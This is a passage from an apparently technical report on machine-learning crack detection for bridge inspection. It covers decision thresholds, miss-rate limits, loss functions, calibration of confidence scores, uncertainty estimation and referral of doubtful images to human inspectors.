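It is fair to object to the cost rule because the figure of 50,000 is invented and people are unlikely to agree on a price for a collapse with cars on the bridge. But any fixed threshold implies some trade-off between misses and false calls, even if nobody states a price. If the scores are probabilities, a threshold t treats a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false call. The team in Ghent used 0.1, which would make a miss only nine times as bad as a false call, though the team never stated such a ratio and its scores were probably not true probabilities.

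A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false call is often enough to set the threshold. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 prevents one miss and adds 1,501 false calls. People who disagree about how bad a collapse would be could still agree that missing a crack is worse than briefly checking undamaged steel 1,501 times. An exact estimate matters only when the choice between thresholds is close.

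The consequences of a miss also depend on where the defect is. A fatigue crack in a nonredundant steel tension member should have a higher C_miss than a hairline crack in a parapet. The cost rule allows for this, as in Elkan's example of credit card fraud, where the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on the amount. Pricing a missed crack at 500 gives a threshold of about 0.01, and raising the price to 50 million lowers the threshold to one in ten million. No test could confirm a score that small, so in practice a person has to look at every image of such a member.

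Weighting missed defects differently for each member requires a reliable record of which member each image shows and what would happen if that member failed. A 3D model like the one in Ghent could supply the location. An engineer has to judge the consequences, but the inspectors at Fern Hollow had not correctly identified the members the bridge depended on.

A third objection is that a low expected cost does not limit the share of defects missed. On a bridge with very few cracks, software could miss half of them at little average cost. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data with one rare class, notes that the cost approach gives no explicit control over an error rate. The alternative, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to set the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and then make false calls as few as possible:

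minimise P(flagged | no defect), subject to P(cleared | defect) ≤ α

In the example, setting α to 5% selects the threshold of 0.2, which gives one miss in 20 defects and 499 false calls. This method does not require deciding how much worse a miss is than a false call. It also works without an estimate of how common defects are, which is an advantage on a bridge with an unknown number of cracks, because the miss rate is measured only among defects and the false-call rate only among non-defects.

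Choosing α is also a judgement. A limit of 5% allows one miss among 20 cracks and 100 among 2,000. Software could also stay within the limit by finding every easy crack and missing every crack at the end of a stiffener. Separate limits for different classes of defect help with this. *HNPclassifier* (2026) describes software that ranks classes by severity and limits how often a case in each class is mistaken for something less serious. An owner could set a much stricter limit for cracks in critical members than for surface cracks in a deck.

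Each limit on missed defects needs its own set of labelled defects. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each one, picked a threshold that just met a 5% error limit on the observed cases. About half of those thresholds exceeded the limit on the full population. With their corrected method, a team needs at least 59 labelled defects to be 95% sure of missing no more than 5% of defects. A 1% limit requires at least 299, and few owners are likely to have photographs of that many different cracks in critical steel members.

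A fixed limit is still the better starting point for those members, because an owner can state it openly and others can test it. If there are too few examples to show that the software meets the limit, it should not clear images of those members. The cost rule suits the rest of the bridge, where a miss means a larger repair bill and the main concern is how reviewers spend their time.

### Pixels, images, defects and structures

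A miss rate is hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as one miss. Suppose a photograph shows two long hairline cracks in a concrete deck, covering 2,900 pixels in total, and a 15 mm fatigue crack at a weld in a critical steel member, covering 100 pixels. The software marks 2,850 pixels of the hairline cracks and none of the fatigue crack.

| Unit counted | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
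| Crack pixels | 2,850 of 3,000 | 95% |
| Images with a crack | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Structures with a crack | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Cracks | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Cracks in critical members | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The software has missed the only crack that could bring the bridge down, yet a paper could truthfully report a recall of 95% or 100%.

Pixel recall can also make software look worse than it is. In *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability*, Murata, Koizumi and colleagues (2026) tested a segmentation network on six images of bridge decks in Japan. Pixel recall was only 0.53 to 0.70, even though they counted a crack pixel as found if the software marked a spot within 0.3 mm of it. Looking at the results, they found that the software had rarely missed a whole crack and had mostly left gaps along cracks that a person could still follow. This is encouraging, but they gave no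 count of whole cracks found and missed.

They also removed specks by deleting any marked area smaller than 4 mm². At their resolution, a line one pixel wide must be about 16 mm long to be kept. That may be sensible for cracks in a concrete deck, but the same filter could delete a short fatigue crack in steel that the network had detected.

Counting by image can be very lenient. In the steel-bridge test, a marked shadow could count as a hit. *CoreDeep* (2022), a paper on crack segmentation, counts a cracked image as missed only if the software marks no pixels in it.

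Rules for scoring predicted boxes can also be lenient. In their 2026 test, Kompanets and colleagues accepted a predicted box if it met any one of three conditions, and a box entirely inside the labelled box always passed. They had good reason to loosen the rule, because the usual measure of overlap is too strict for long, thin cracks. But the labelled box around a diagonal crack is mostly clean steel, so a small box containing only clean steel would count as a correct detection.

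They also measured the share of total crack length that was missed. In a simulated set of cracks that varied widely in length and averaged 118 mm, the software missed 9% of the total length, compared with 12% for the curve from the Purdue inspectors. Length is closer than pixels to what engineers care about, but as Kompanets and colleagues say, many missed short cracks and a few missed long ones can give the same total.

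The false-call rate also depends on whether it is measured per image patch or per photograph. If software divides each photograph into 100 patches and wrongly flags 5% of clean patches, a clean photograph has a 99% chance of at least one false call, assuming the errors are independent. A per-patch rate that sounds low would therefore send nearly every photograph to a reviewer.

For safety, it is most useful to count misses by physical defect and report critical members separately. False calls are best counted as the number of places a reviewer has to examine, after merging repeated views of the same spot, as the Ghent team did. An owner may also want to know the chance of missing at least one defect in the whole structure. With 20 cracks, a recall of 95% and independent misses, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

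### Training a network to avoid misses

Teams can also penalize misses more heavily during training, when the computer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. The usual loss, cross-entropy, counts every image or pixel equally, so the plentiful background dominates the total.

Focal loss reduces the influence of easy cases. For an example whose correct label the network gives a probability of p, the loss is

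focal loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × ln p

α is a class weight, unrelated to the miss limit above, and γ is often 2. Setting γ = 2 multiplies the loss by 0.01 for an easy example with p = 0.9 and by 0.49 for a hard one with p = 0.3. Focal loss therefore mainly gives hard examples more relative weight, whether they are cracks or stains, and only α can give extra weight to cracks as a class.

Tversky loss weighs the two errors directly:

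Tversky loss = 1 − hits / (hits + a × false calls + b × misses)

The formula counts pixels, each as a fraction set by its score. *CrackSegFlow* (2026) uses a focal variant with a = 0.3 and b = 0.75. With those weights in the plain formula, missing 20 pixels of a 100-pixel crack gives a loss of 0.16, while finding all 100 and wrongly marking 20 others gives 0.06. *CrackSegFlow* reports that its loss consistently beat a common alternative in early trials, but that loss also included a term for crack edges, so the unequal weights may not explain the whole gain.

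The bridge-deck experiments in *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* allow a more direct comparison. The counts below follow from the paper's published rates and its test set of 304 cracked and 1,739 clean images.

| Training method | Misses | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 109 | 39 |
| Focal loss | 107 | 51 |
| Cross-entropy with extra weight on cracks | 96 | 56 |
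| Showing cracked images more often | 97 | 45 |
| Simulated blur, shadow and fog | 77 | 85 |
| Simulated conditions and focal loss | 87 | 54 |
| The same, with an added attention module | 97 | 41 |

Focal loss alone found two more cracked images and made 12 more false calls. Simulating bad photographs reduced misses far more than any change to the loss. The team recommended the version with the attention module, which helps the network focus on relevant parts of the image, because it makes fewer false calls. Compared with simulating bad photographs alone, that version misses 20 more cracked images and makes 44 fewer false calls. The choice makes sense only if a missed crack is less than 2.2 times as bad as a false call, which is hard to defend for a bridge. *Automatic Classification and Segmentation of Tunnel Cracks Based on Deep Learning* (2025) takes the opposite view. Its network found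 82% of crack pixels at a precision of 63%, and the paper describes raising recall further at the expense of precision as reasonable.

The table gives a single result for each method, and ordinary cross-entropy with a lower threshold would also have found more cracks. Without full curves of misses against false positives, we can't tell whether a new loss function made the network better at separating cracks from background or only traded more false positives for fewer misses. The same doubt applies to Murata, Koizumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Learning Method Combining a Penalty for False Negatives*, who penalised misses heavily early in training and then worked on false positives. Their two summary scores improved significantly on real bridge decks, but each score combines misses and false positives, so the improvement does not establish that misses fell.

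In *A Convolutional Cost-Sensitive Crack Localization Algorithm*, Sajedi and Liang (2019) compared training a network with extra weight on crack pixels against training one with equal weights and then changing its decision rule to account for how rare cracks are. The weighted network had the highest recall and the lowest precision, while the changed decision rule gave the best precision-recall curve overall. These differences are uncertain because the dataset had only 118 images and the people labelling them missed some cracks that the networks found.

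In 2001, Elkan also recommended training on the data as they are, then applying the costs when deciding. Rebalancing the training data can in theory have the same effect as moving the threshold, but at these costs, matching a threshold of 0.0001 would mean keeping only one clean image in 10,000 or giving each cracked image 10,000 times the weight. Moderate weighting can still help a network learn what a rare crack looks like.

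Weighting also changes what the scores mean. If cracks count w times as much in an otherwise ordinary cross-entropy loss, a network that fits its training data well gives a score s to images whose true probability of a crack is

p = s / (s + w × (1 − s))

When the training loss weights defect examples by w = 10, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a defect probability of 0.09. A team that trains this way and then compares the raw scores with the threshold from the cost rule counts the cost of a miss twice.

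## Calibration of confidence scores

Giving cracks extra weight in training distorts a network's scores in a known way, so a formula can undo it. Most distortions come without a formula, and a team can find them only by comparing scores with labelled images. Scores are perfectly calibrated if, for every score s,

P(defect | score = s) = s

where the bar means "given that". Of the regions scored 0.001, for example, one in a thousand contains a defect. The definition applies to groups of regions, so no single photograph can prove a score of 0.2 right or wrong.

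### Accuracy, ranking and crack width

Software can be accurate but badly calibrated. In *Beyond CLIP*, Megahed and Chen (2026) tested several general-purpose image models on factory photographs, including 78 of metal pans, half of them defective. A model called Jev classified all 78 correctly, but its scores were off by 0.2 on average. Since every answer was right, the scores must have been under-confident, meaning too close to 0.5. Over-confident scores are too close to 0 or 1.

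Ranking is separate from calibration and is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random defective image scores higher than a random sound one. On the same pans, an older model called CLIP had an AUC of 0.999, so it ranked almost every defective pan above almost every sound one. It still missed 28 of the 39 defective pans at a threshold of 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score from a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration without changing its AUC.

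A score for the presence of a crack also doesn't show how well the software has measured it. Pradhan and Sarlo (2026), in *A Calibrated Post-Processing Layer for Tolerance-Compliant Crack-Width Measurement*, consider software that marks the full length of a crack but extends too far on both sides. If the overlap (the area shared by the marked and true crack, divided by the area that either covers) is 0.80, the measured width is 1/0.80 of the true width, or 25% too large. A 0.3 mm crack would measure 0.375 mm, even if its score was a well-calibrated 0.99. Nine of the ten segmentation programs they tested made cracks too wide. "Calibrated" in their title refers to tuning against known widths, not confidence. Uncertainty about width should be given as a range in millimetres and checked by counting how often a caliper reading falls inside it.

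### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, a team sorts labelled images into bins by score and plots the share of each bin that contains a defect against the bin's mean score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. A point below it means that the scores are too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |share with a defect − mean score|

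The table applies this to the hypothetical software from the threshold example, which searched 10,000 images for 20 cracks. The counts follow from the earlier table, and the mean scores are invented.

| Score | Images | With a crack | Mean score | Share with a crack | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 22 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.545 | 0.405 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 95 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.053 | 0.597 | 0.0057 |
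| 0.2 to 0.5 | 401 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.295 | 0.0118 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 1,502 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.099 | 0.0149 |
| Below 0.05 | 7,980 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0080 |

The ECE is only 0.041, even though images scored between 0.5 and 0.9 contain a crack about one-twelfth as often as their scores imply. There are only 95 of these images, so they hardly affect the ECE. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes two alternatives that ignore the number of images in each bin. Average calibration error gives every bin equal weight and is 0.28 here. Maximum calibration error is the error in the worst bin, which is 0.60. Both are noisy when a bin holds only a few images.

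The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Calculating it doesn't require bins. The Brier score improves when confidence scores are better calibrated and when they better separate cracked images from clean ones.

Many papers draw reliability diagrams using the model's confidence in whichever label it chose, instead of its score for a defect. This can hide the most important error, which is underestimating the risk of defects in images the model clears. Suppose 100 images score 0.9 for a crack and all have cracks, while another 100 score 0.1 and 20 have cracks. The model's confidence in its chosen label is 0.9 for both groups, and it is right on 180 of the 200 images, so the diagram shows perfect calibration. But the images it labels crack-free include 20 with cracks, twice as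 many as their scores imply.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attack-inspired Calibration Loss for Calibrating Crack Recognition*, studied calibration on three sets of crack images, including one they collected from real bridges. Existing classifiers were over-confident in some places and under-confident in others. The researchers attribute the under-confidence to the varied sizes and shapes of cracks, and the over-confident errors to background texture. Their diagrams use confidence in the chosen label, so they show that the scores are unreliable but not how often a classifier confidently labels a cracked surface as crack-free.

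### When nearly everything is background

A model can achieve an excellent ECE without detecting any cracks. If it scores all 10,000 images 0.001, its ECE is 0.001, because the true share of cracked images is 0.002. The table compares this model with the hypothetical software, before and after replacing each score with the share of cracked images in its bin.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
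| The software's own scores | 0.041 | 0.0101 |
| 0.001 for every image | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| The software's scores after the replacement | 0 | 0.0013 |

The useless model does better than the software's original scores on both measures. The software has the better Brier score only after the repair, and even then the difference is small in absolute terms. The ECE of zero is automatic, because the repair used the same images as the test. A calibration figure for rare defects therefore means little unless a paper also gives the figure for a constant score.

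Networks sometimes learn to detect no damage at all. Abtahi (2026), in *Automated Multi-Class Structural Damage Detection and Segmentation*, trained a network partly on drone photographs in which cracks covered 1.8% of the pixels. Without extra weight on cracks, the network labelled every pixel as background, which gave it high accuracy but no overlap with the real cracks.

The same problem affects the best-documented calibration results for cracks. Rathnakumar, Pang and Liu (2023), in *Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty Quantification for Crack Detection*, built a segmentation network with extra training on crack edges. This edge training and a simple correction to the scores reduced the ECE from 0.147 to 0.090 on DeepCrack, a public set with 78 test images, and from 0.099 to 0.059 on CrackForest, a set of road photographs with 18 test images. On DeepCrack, the edge training accounted for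 most of the improvement and the correction for less than a quarter.

Cracks cover less than 2% of the pixels in CrackForest. By the paper's printed formula, a network that scored every pixel zero would have an ECE below 0.02, about a third of the best reported ECE. When Rathnakumar and colleagues plotted the two classes separately for DeepCrack, the background was very well calibrated and the crack class much less so.

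*Deep Learning Volumetric Segmentation for Prediction of Cavity Geometry (2026)*, which studies cavities in underground mining, reports an unweighted expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.107 alongside the ordinary ECE, because the ordinary figure favours the majority class. For the positive class alone, the calibration error of individual networks stayed between 0.15 and 0.20 after correction. The paper advises readers to treat the outputs as relative scores rather than probabilities, which would also be a sensible default for crack-detection software.

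Calibrated pixel scores don't give the probability that an image contains a crack, because that also depends on how the pixels are related. Suppose 1,000 pixels each have a calibrated score of 0.01. If they all belong to one line that is either a crack or a stain, the chance of a crack is about 1%, but if the pixels are independent, it is over 99.9%. Calibration therefore has to be measured on whatever unit the software clears or flags, such as an image or a location on the bridge.

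### Why tiny scores are the hardest to check

The cost rule in the earlier example clears an image only if its probability of a crack is below 0.0001. Confirming a rate that low at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 images with such scores, all of them crack-free. The lowest bin in the table has only 7,980 images. None had a crack, but there would be a 9% chance of finding none even if the true rate were 0.0003, three times the limit. At 95% confidence, the result is consistent with any rate up to about 0.0004.

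Ordinary reliability diagrams hide miscalibration among very low scores. With ten equal bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1, so images scored 0.0001 and 0.09 share one point on the plot. Narrower bins near zero would separate them, but each would hold even fewer images.

Labelling mistakes also limit how low an error rate a dataset can confirm. If one "clean" label in 1,000 is wrong because the labeller overlooked a crack, the dataset cannot confirm a rate of one in 10,000, however large it is.

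Software may also erase the differences between tiny scores. Before recalibrating their scores, Megahed and Chen raised everything below 0.005 to 0.005 to avoid infinite values in the calculation. That did little harm in a test where half the parts were defective. On a bridge, it would give images scored 0.0001 and 0.004 the same result, although the cost rule treats those two scores very differently.

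### Repairing the scores

A team can correct the scores without retraining the network, by fitting a formula to a calibration set. Two common methods begin by converting each score to a logit, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts a logit back to a score.

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by one number, T:

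p = σ(logit(s) / T)

The team runs the network on the calibration images, then tries different values of T and keeps the one that minimises log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). It uses this T for every new image. A T above 1 corrects over-confidence by pulling scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91.

Small scores change proportionally much more. With T = 2, a score of 0.0001 becomes 0.01, a hundred times larger. Even T = 1.1 more than doubles it, so a slight error in T can move an image across the cost threshold.

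Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores and leaves 0.5 unchanged. It moves the other scores either all toward 0.5 or all away from it, so it cannot fully correct classifiers like those tested by Chen and colleagues, which were over-confident and under-confident at the same time. Their alternative, applied during training, counts how many small, deliberate changes to an image's internal features are needed to flip the network's answer. Answers that flip easily are more often wrong, so the training loss lowers their confidence relative to the others. They report better calibration than existing methods on all three sets of images.

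**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b:

p = σ(a + b × logit(s))

The parameter a shifts all the scores up or down, so Platt scaling can correct for defects being rarer than the scores suggest. Setting b = 1 and a = −ln 10 (about −2.3) gives the earlier formula for undoing a training weight of 10.

Megahed and Chen found that Platt scaling reduced the Brier score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and factory task. On the metal pan task, however, scaling lowered CLIP's accuracy from 91% to 64% and caused it to miss 28 defective pans. That task had only ten labelled images per class outside the test set, and none were set aside purely for calibration. CLIP's ranking of the pans was nearly perfect before and after scaling, but the fitted formula gave most of the defective pans scores below 0.5.

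The other calibration sets contained equal numbers of sound and defective parts, so a calibrated score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of a defect only where half of all parts are defective. On a bridge where 0.2% of images show a crack, and the images are otherwise comparable, the same score would mean a 1.8% probability. A team that calibrates on a balanced set has to adjust its scores for the actual defect rate, or they will be far too high where defects are rare.

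**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability of a defect never decreases as the score rises, so it doesn't need a formula relating the two. It sorts the calibration images by score and labels each defect 1 and each clean image 0. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method replaces the neighbours with their average, and it repeats this until no value is lower than the one before. For six images, the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become the probabilities 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

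Isotonic regression can follow any pattern of over- and under-confidence, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. It also assigns a crack probability of exactly zero to every image that scores below the lowest-scoring crack in the calibration set, which no finite set can justify. In the factory tests, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in eight of ten comparisons, but a much higher log loss in some. Predicted probabilities of zero and one could explain this, since log loss penalizes confident errors severely. Where a false clearance could be fatal, Platt scaling is the safer choice unless there are many labelled defects.

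When segmentation software distinguishes several kinds of damage, some methods of calibrating its confidence scores can also change which kind it assigns to a pixel. Temperature scaling leaves the highest-scoring class of each pixel unchanged, but more flexible methods, which adjust each class separately, can change it and alter the outline of the object. Such changes made the segmentation worse in experiments on medical and everyday images, reported by Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*. An inspection team could therefore improve its calibration figures but lose part of a crack, so it should measure missed defects again after using one of the more flexible methods.

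Calibration usually treats each pixel as a separate case. A hundred photographs may contain a billion pixels, but predictions for pixels along the same crack tend to be right or wrong together. The number of different cracks in the calibration set is therefore a better guide than the number of pixels to how reliable the recalibration is. Even with many cracks, recalibration may fail on an unfamiliar structure.

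### Defects without a score

A box detector like the one in Ghent scores only the boxes it draws. Its scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 enclose a real defect. Calibration is therefore evidence about precision but not about recall, the share of real defects the detector finds. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on a bridge with 200 defects and scores them all 0.8, and 80 of the boxes enclose a real defect, each a different one. The scores are calibrated, but the detector has missed 120 defects. Recalibration can't recover those defects because it only adjusts existing scores.

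The result also depends on what counts as a correct box. Under a lenient rule, such as accepting any box inside the labelled one, more boxes count as correct, so the same scores look better justified.

A team can include missed defects in the measurement by dividing each photograph into fixed cells. Each cell gets the highest score of any box that touches it, or zero if there is none. Missed defects then fall in cells scored zero, and the team can estimate the share of those cells that contain a defect. This works only if someone has searched those cells independently of the software.

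Some newer systems return bounding boxes without confidence scores. *Cracks in the Foundation (2026)* tested Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The prompt contained instructions to give the coordinates of every crack, rust patch, spall and three other kinds of surface condition, but none to give confidence scores. Without scores, a team cannot lower the confidence threshold to catch more defects.

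### Blurred images and unfamiliar surfaces

A score of 0.5 may come from a blurred photograph of ordinary concrete or from a sharp photograph of a material that was absent from the training data. The first case illustrates aleatoric (data) uncertainty, which comes from the image itself, for example from blur, noise, poor light or a crack edge that fades into the concrete. The second illustrates epistemic (model) uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training.

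The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. Flying closer or using a faster shutter reduces the uncertainty from a blurred image, while more training examples would not. Labelled examples would help with the unfamiliar material, but a second photograph of the same quality would add little.

dos Santos, Chassignet and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for a deep learning models for image-based crack segmentation*, investigated both kinds at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. They photographed beams in bending tests, where a press loads the middle of a beam that rests on supports at its ends. Of the image problems they examined, blur and noise had a substantial effect on the probability of detecting cracks, while the network coped well with different camera angles. Adding to the training images made detection more robust. They also used the uncertainty of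 the network to map how far the two sides of each crack might have moved. Beams in a laboratory are much cleaner than a bridge in service, so the findings are more useful for choosing camera settings than for estimating miss rates.

Model uncertainty and data uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Rathnakumar and colleagues first tried their method on an artificial problem with two interlocking crescents of points. As they added training data, the model uncertainty fell but the data uncertainty did not, as theory predicts. On crack images, the model uncertainty fell, but not steadily towards zero. In the main comparison, their average measure of data uncertainty was between 1.01 and 1.04 for every network on both datasets, so it hardly distinguished one dataset from the other.

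### Dropout, ensembles and learned variance

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Software normally turns dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the results is the score, and their spread is a measure of model uncertainty. Ten results near 0.6 for a pixel indicate a consistently uncertain score, whereas results ranging from 0.1 to 0.95 show that each result depends on which units were switched off.

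*Attention Fusion for Bridge Deck Delamination Detection (2025)* warns that switching the whole network back to training mode to activate dropout also disturbs other layers, so only the dropout layers should be switched.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The average of their outputs is the confidence score, and their disagreement measures model uncertainty. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation (2026)* notes that researchers regard ensembles as a gold standard, but that the computation required rises in proportion to the number of networks. It tests a version that needs less computation because the networks share the large first stage and differ only in the last.

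Neither ensembles nor dropout guarantees calibration. *Torch-Uncertainty (2025)* compared ensembles of four networks with ten dropout runs on driving scenes, and the ensembles did best on most measures but not on calibration. *Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation (2025)* tested both methods on retinal blood vessels, which are thin and branching like cracks. On a set of 20 eye images, the ensemble was clearly under-confident, while dropout was better calibrated. Averaging pulls scores away from 0 and 1, which helps over-confident networks but harms well-calibrated ones, so a team should check calibration after averaging.

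The third method, learned variance, has the network give two numbers for each pixel: its score ŷ and a variance σ², which estimates the data uncertainty. With y as the true label, a common loss is

loss = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong score, but the second term grows with the variance, which keeps the network from assigning a large variance to every pixel. Suppose a pixel's score is wrong by 0.9. The loss is 2.90 if the variance is 0.1, but only 0.40 if it is 0.81. The network can therefore reduce its loss on a difficult pixel by raising the variance, without improving the score. In crack detection, the difficult pixels often belong to faint cracks.

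Learned variance needs only one run per image. To compare computing times, suppose each of the 1,282 Ghent photographs had 20 megapixels and the software cut it into 125 patches. *UnGAP* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds on a data-centre graphics processor for its own learned-variance network and for the one by Rathnakumar and colleagues. The speed for the Rathnakumar network is almost certainly for a single run.

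| Method | Runs per patch | Time for the whole flight |
|---|---|---|
| UnGAP, learned variance | 1 | 18 minutes |
| Ensemble of four networks | 4 | 2 hours |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 25 | 12.6 hours |

The last two rows use the slower network. Twelve hours is too long for a drone that has to decide in flight whether to take a closer photograph, but it matters little for a report due weeks later. For critical members, computing time is a weak reason to choose the faster method.

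### Tests on structures

*Model Uncertainty Quantification for Reliable Deep Vision Structural Health Monitoring* (Sajedi and Liang, 2020) describes an early use of dropout in structural inspection. Sajedi and Liang tested it on 118 photographs of road surfaces, 436 of damaged bridges and laboratory columns, and 236 of highway bridges, in which the network had to label parts such as columns and foundations. They kept a fifth of each set for testing and ran each test image through the network 50 times with half the units switched off.

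With the preferred decision rule, recall of crack pixels was 88% and precision was 60%, compared with 81% and 56% for a network without dropout. Damage recall rose only from 66% to 68%. Training with dropout often improves a network trained on few images, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from averaging 50 runs.

Uncertainty was high along the edges of cracks and on stains that the network mistook for cracks. In one photograph the network missed most of the damage, but uncertainty was high in the missed area, so a person could have been warned. In a photograph of a column in a laboratory, the network identified the column correctly but labelled the roof above it as a bridge superstructure, the part that carries the road, with low uncertainty. All 50 versions of the network were trained on the same bridge photographs, in which whatever was above a column was usually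 superstructure. Versions that share a gap in their training can all give the same wrong answer, and low uncertainty is then no evidence that the answer is right.

Sajedi and Liang judged the link between uncertainty and error largely by comparing images and did not report calibration error. They also trained a second network to correct the first network's output using its uncertainty. For cracks, this raised precision from 60% to 64% but lowered recall from 88% to 83%, a poor tradeoff where missed cracks are dangerous.

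Three years later, Rathnakumar and colleagues did measure calibration, using 25 dropout runs. They also tried Bayes by Backprop, a method that learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the network. It had the lowest ECE on both datasets, with 0.060 on CrackForest and 0.070 on DeepCrack, compared with 0.069 and 0.123 for ordinary dropout. CrackForest had 18 test images and DeepCrack had 78, so the smaller difference, on CrackForest, could easily be chance.

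UnGAP (2026) uses learned variance to improve the segmentation itself. Li and colleagues changed the loss so that difficult pixels keep more influence in training. They also feed the variance map back into the network, which adjusts its processing where the variance is high. On CrackSeg9k, which has about 11,000 images, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61% for the basic network, 68% with learned variance and 74% with the feedback. A final component for crack edges raised the F1 score to 75%, although recall fell from 75% to 73%.

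The UnGAP paper calls the resulting uncertainty "calibrated", but it measures only precision, recall and F1. These metrics don't show whether pixels with high variance are wrong more often, or by how much. The paper also gives two recall figures for another dataset, CrackVision12K, 91% and 88%, one in the text and the other in the table. The results are good evidence that variance can help a network find cracks, but they don't yet show that an engineer can read the variance as a probability of error.

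### Confidence in words

A vision-language model can state its confidence if asked. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much? (2025)* prompts models for an answer followed by a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, and it can differ from the probability that the model computes internally for the words of its answer. That internal probability is not reliable either. In *Instinct vs. Reflection (2026)*, its expected calibration error (ECE) for the older model GPT-4o was 8% on one set of general image questions and 28% on another, so good calibration on one kind of image does not guarantee good calibration on another.

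*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence (2026)* tested whether stated confidence depends on the reasoning before it by varying parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning and comparing the confidence that followed. In roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, the model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed. Training meant to improve calibration made this slightly more common. Such a model could still be calibrated on average, just as software that is right 80% of the time is calibrated if it states 80% confidence for every image. However, that score can't be used to pick out the doubtful images.

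There appears to be no published measurement of stated confidence on photographs of structures. *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (2026) tested 18 models on recognising, locating and outlining façade defects, but not on stated confidence. Even a well-calibrated model would need a finer scale than the usual prompts allow, because the cost rule would clear an image at a probability of 0.01%. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* asks for a whole number from 0 to 10. Even with whole percentages, the lowest value above zero is 1%, which is 100 times the threshold.

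## Abstention and referral to a person

If the software cannot justify a defect probability as low as 0.01%, it has no sound basis for clearing an image under the cost rule. Instead of reporting a defect, it can abstain and refer the location to a person. A referral is useful only if the next step can determine whether there is a defect, and the right next step depends on why the software abstained.

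### Three grounds for abstaining

Some images cannot show the defect because they are too coarse, blurred or dark, or because something covers the surface. The steel-bridge images that Kompanets and colleagues used range from 600 × 450 to 4,608 × 3,456 pixels, and often show dust, oil, water stains or insects. If each image spanned 2 m of girder, a pixel would cover 3.3 mm of steel in the smallest and 0.43 mm in the largest.

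A low crack score for an unreadable image means very little. If 0.2% of the images of a bridge show a crack, a photograph too blurred to show one leaves the probability of a crack at that spot at about 0.2%, even if the software scores it 0.00001. The remedy is to photograph the spot again, from closer or in better light. If dirt covers the steel, someone has to clean it first. A program can often recognise an unreadable image without the crack detector, by measuring sharpness and brightness and using the drone's distance to calculate how much surface each pixel covers.

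In other images the surface is clearly visible but the evidence is ambiguous. A dark line beside a weld could be a crack, a scratch in the paint or the edge of a stain. Another photograph of the same quality would add little, so the image should go to an expert, who can compare other views and earlier inspection records. Even that may not be enough. On some of the bridges in the Kompanets dataset, inspectors had to remove paint at the ends of a crack to see how far it ran.

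The scene may also be unfamiliar, for example a riveted wrought-iron truss when the software was trained on welded steel. The score is then unreliable whatever its value, so the software needs a separate measure of how much the image differs from its training data. The safest response is a hands-on inspection of that part of the structure, which also produces labelled examples for later use. An engineer who knows the material may be able to judge that part from photographs, but should search the whole image, not only the places the software marked.

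Software should record the reason for each referral, because the owner cannot tell from the label "uncertain" alone whether to send a drone, an engineer or an access vehicle.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gave the basic rule for abstention. Suppose every wrong decision costs 1, and a referral costs d and always produces the right answer. If p is the probability of a defect, software that picks the likelier answer is wrong with probability 1 − max(p, 1 − p). Referral is therefore cheaper when

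max(p, 1 − p) < 1 − d

With d = 0.1, the software decides only when it is at least 90% sure. If d is above 0.5, it never refers a case to a person, because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

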